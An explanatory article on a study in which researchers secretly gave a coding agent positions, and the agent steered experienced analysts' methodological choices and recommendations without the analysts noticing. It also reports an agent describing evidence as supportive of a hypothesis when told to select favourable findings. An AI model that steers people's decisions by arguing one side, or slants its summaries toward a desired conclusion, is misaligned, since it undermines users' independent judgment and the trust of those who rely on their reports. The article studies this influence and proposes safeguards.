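Programmers who no longer approve each command may still discuss the general approach with the agent, and the agent can influence the method through that discussion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code, does the calculations and gives advice while the expert makes the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has.

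The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the programme to all members or end it. Along the way, they made four choices of method, each between two defensible options.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the researchers gave the agent its position in a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see. They also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the researchers had set the agent's position.

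### Why 50% would mean no influence

Suppose 80% of analysts would choose to measure crop yield per hectare, whichever measure the agent favoured. When the coin makes the agent favour yield per hectare, 80% of analysts agree with it, and when the coin makes it favour the other measure, 20% do. Each happens about half the time, so the average is about 50%. The average would be the same if 95% or 30% of analysts preferred yield per hectare. Random assignment therefore lets the researchers measure the agent's influence without knowing what the analysts would have chosen alone.

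The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The table combines the options listed in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) with the rates in OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
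| Weighting | By production, so large farms count more | Every farm counts equally | 90% |
| Comparison | Farms' results, adjusted for other differences between the farms | Changes over time in the two groups of farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members of the cooperative | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

Specialists in causal inference may have had firmer views on how to compare farms than on how to measure a harvest, but with 50 people these differences could be due to chance.

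The agent decided fewer than 86% of the choices, because some would have matched its position by luck. Suppose some analysts always follow the agent and the rest ignore it but still agree with it half the time. To produce 86% agreement, the followers must account for 72% of the choices, since 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same effect as a gap, with analysts picking an option 72 percentage points more often when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

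### How the agent's view became the analyst's

On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal they hear, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent often supplied their first one.

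The agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already stated a preference. When it favoured the other option, they switched 60% of the time. Probably few of them would have switched anyway as they learned more about the data, because only 6% switched when the agent agreed with them. The 60% comes from a small number of cases. If all 50 analysts made all four choices, they stated a preference before the agent did on at most about 46 of the 200, and the agent would have disagreed with them on roughly half of those.

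Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the 15% as people who said their arguments came from the AI, but the paper counts any mention of the agent, so the share who credited it may be lower.

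Analysts who left out the agent weren't necessarily hiding its influence or unaware of it. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for that measure, just as they might repeat a point from a textbook without naming the book. The analysts' own impressions were also a poor guide to the agent's influence. In the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but according to OBOZ.UA the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident as everybody else.

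This happens without AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the professionals largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

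### From a choice of measure to a recommendation

The choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost shows how an argument about method can affect the result. Suppose that advised farms harvest a little more than they would have without the programme, partly because their advisers persuade them to buy more fertilizer. (The figures and arguments in this example are invented.)

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
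|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest per hectare | 5.00 tonnes | 5.25 tonnes | +5% |
| Operating cost per hectare | $1,000 | $1,040 | +4% |
| Harvest per $1,000 of operating cost | 5.00 tonnes | 5.05 tonnes | +1% |

An agent that favours yield per hectare could argue that farmers understand this measure and that fertilizer prices don't affect it. The analyst finds this reasonable and approves. The agent writes the code, which runs correctly, and the analyst reports that the programme raised productivity by 5%. The cooperative's threshold for extending the programme was a gain of 3–4%, so the analyst recommends extending it. The analyst explains that yield per hectare is the better measure because it doesn't depend on input prices.

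If the coin had landed the other way, the agent could have argued, just as reasonably, that any farm can harvest more by spending more, so the programme should count as a success only if farms get more for their money. The same analyst, with the same data, might then have reported a gain of 1% and recommended ending the programme.

The agent also favoured one of the two recommendations, again chosen by a coin toss, but this had less effect than its positions on method. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. By then the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they were harder to persuade.

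TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives two p-values for this effect. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent's position had no effect. It was 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for some characteristics of the participants. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Counting both directions would roughly double the values, to about 0.07 and 0.14, so neither would be below 0.05. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered their main analysis in advance, though 17 participants had already started by then.

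Despite this result, the recommendations may still have depended on the agent. In a further analysis, the agent's randomly chosen positions on the four methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with 50 people and 16 possible combinations of positions, some of the improvement could be luck. But an influence is plausible, since the choice of method changes the estimate and the estimate largely determines the recommendation.

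### Whether following a good argument is a loss of judgment

These analysts had process alignment as Terry and colleagues define it. They could see, discuss and change the method, and they agreed to it. Yet for most choices a coin toss had settled the method, because it decided which option the agent argued for and the analyst accepted that option. The definition requires the user and the system to agree, but the user may have reached that agreement simply by adopting the system's position.

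Editable steps and plans would not necessarily have helped. A step that reads "calculate yield per hectare" shows the analyst which measure the agent used, but not that another measure would lead to a different recommendation. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for mistakes will miss this kind of influence, because the choice of measure isn't a mistake. A sufficiently careful reader could, however, have caught the faulty plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

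It also complicates Anthropic's finding that people make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code. If an agent argues for an approach and the user agrees, the transcript may show the user making the decision.

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. The objection has considerable merit, because the agent was honest, both options were defensible, and the analysts knew little about farming. It is sensible for an expert to take a colleague's advice in such a situation, and insisting on reaching every conclusion alone would waste a lot of time. Following the agent also didn't make the analysts' methods less valid.

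However, most of the choices would have gone the other way if the agent had argued for the other option. The analysts may have been right that the argument they heard was good, but choosing between two defensible methods requires comparing it with the equally good argument for the other, and they can't often have done that. In the example, the analysts would have to ask whether the cooperative cares more about the size of the harvest or its cost, and they could easily skip that question after hearing the agent argue for one measure.

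This matters more when someone else relies on the choice. A farmer analysing her own fields loses little by accepting the agent's preference. The cooperative has more to lose, because it hired an analyst for an independent judgment and will take the analyst's signature on the report as evidence that it got one.

### What an ordinary agent would do

An ordinary agent might have less influence than the agents in this study, because the researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to make the effect measurable. The study also covered only one task, with synthetic data, and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The participants were new to agriculture, and almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Someone who has studied farms for 20 years would probably be harder to persuade about how to measure a harvest.

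When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favour anything, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, this model would therefore push nearly everyone in the same direction, whereas the coin tosses in the experiment pushed different analysts in different directions. If ten teams used it to evaluate similar programmes and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would look like independent confirmation, but they may only have accepted the same advice.

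*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found much less uniformity in another setting, when it compared AI agents with teams of human researchers who had analysed the same data. OpenAI's Codex agent used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a substantially wider one. Both studies can be right, because an agent may vary a great deal in which variables and models it uses but still nearly always choose the same side of a simple question, such as whether to count every farm equally. Neither study is enough to conclude that agents in general share a method.

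The study gives little information about how the analysts would have done without AI. Besides the 50 who used the agent, 11 people chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The agent may well have prevented some errors, a real benefit to weigh against its influence. But those 11 were less experienced on average, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the agent.

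### Hearing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could give the best argument for each option. Their trial didn't test this, but it gives some reason to expect it would help. The agent in the trial seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". Giving both arguments would help less if analysts responded by asking which option the agent recommended.

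Turner, a data scientist, thinks users can get much of this from a carefully written AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for a coding agent. The instructions would require the agent to state each choice of method and explain why the analyst might choose differently. Users would need to check that the agent follows them, as with instructions to propose a plan and wait for approval.

Turner also wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. An agent can help by calculating the result both ways. In the farm example, the analyst would see gains of 5% and 1%, on either side of the threshold, and would know that the choice of measure decides the recommendation. Four choices with two options each make 16 combinations, and an agent can run them all. If 15 support extending the programme, the analyst can reasonably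 leave the method to the agent, but if only eight do, the cooperative needs to know that the answer depends on the method. This would let the analyst concentrate on the choices that matter, although it can't reveal the effect of an option that neither the analyst nor the agent has thought of.

### Asking for the user's view first

The researchers also suggest that the agent ask what the analyst thinks before giving its own opinion. The trial gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The agent's position changed the rate of switching by 53 percentage points among analysts who had already stated a preference, compared with 72 points across all choices. Having stated a view therefore seems to give analysts some protection from the agent's influence, but not much. Asking for a view may protect them even less, because analysts who volunteered one were probably surer of it than those who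 answered only because the agent asked would be.

Telling an agent what analysis is wanted can also improve its choice of method. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 analysed medical data that showed a harmful effect. Its results differed depending on whether the researchers called the cause a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X", though the evidence was the same. When they added guidance about the intended analysis, for example that it should estimate the total effect on disease, the results for the vaccine moved closer to the others. The experiment had no human analysts, so it shows only that clear guidance can reduce the effect of an agent's own expectations.

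But if users also reveal which conclusion they hope for, the agent may present the evidence as supporting it. In a test described in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, researchers told the agents to select findings that supported a hypothesis. Claude Code's numerical estimates hardly changed, but it described the evidence as supportive almost every time. An analyst who read only the summary would have thought the hypothesis was confirmed.

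It therefore seems best to tell the agent what the analysis should measure and why, but to leave out any preferred conclusion. KIberblick recommends that users write down which way they lean before they type the first prompt. If they keep the note private, they can compare the agent's advice with it without influencing that advice. They can also check later whether they changed their minds, which the analysts' own explanations mostly didn't show.

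Encouraging people to be more careful may help less. TecnoAndroid reports on five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI made people much less willing to admit ignorance, cut their accuracy to about a third, and almost doubled their confidence. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Such incentives would have helped the farm analysts even less, because they were choosing between defensible options and had no single correct answer to find.

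These remedies take time, and nobody will write a note or compare 16 results before every minor choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend that organizations decide in advance which decisions need an expert's own judgment and set aside time for them. The cooperative might require that judgment for the measure of productivity and let the agent choose the chart format. It could also ask a second analyst to choose a measure without seeing the first analyst's reasons, preferably before consulting any agent, because the same model would probably give both analysts the same argument.
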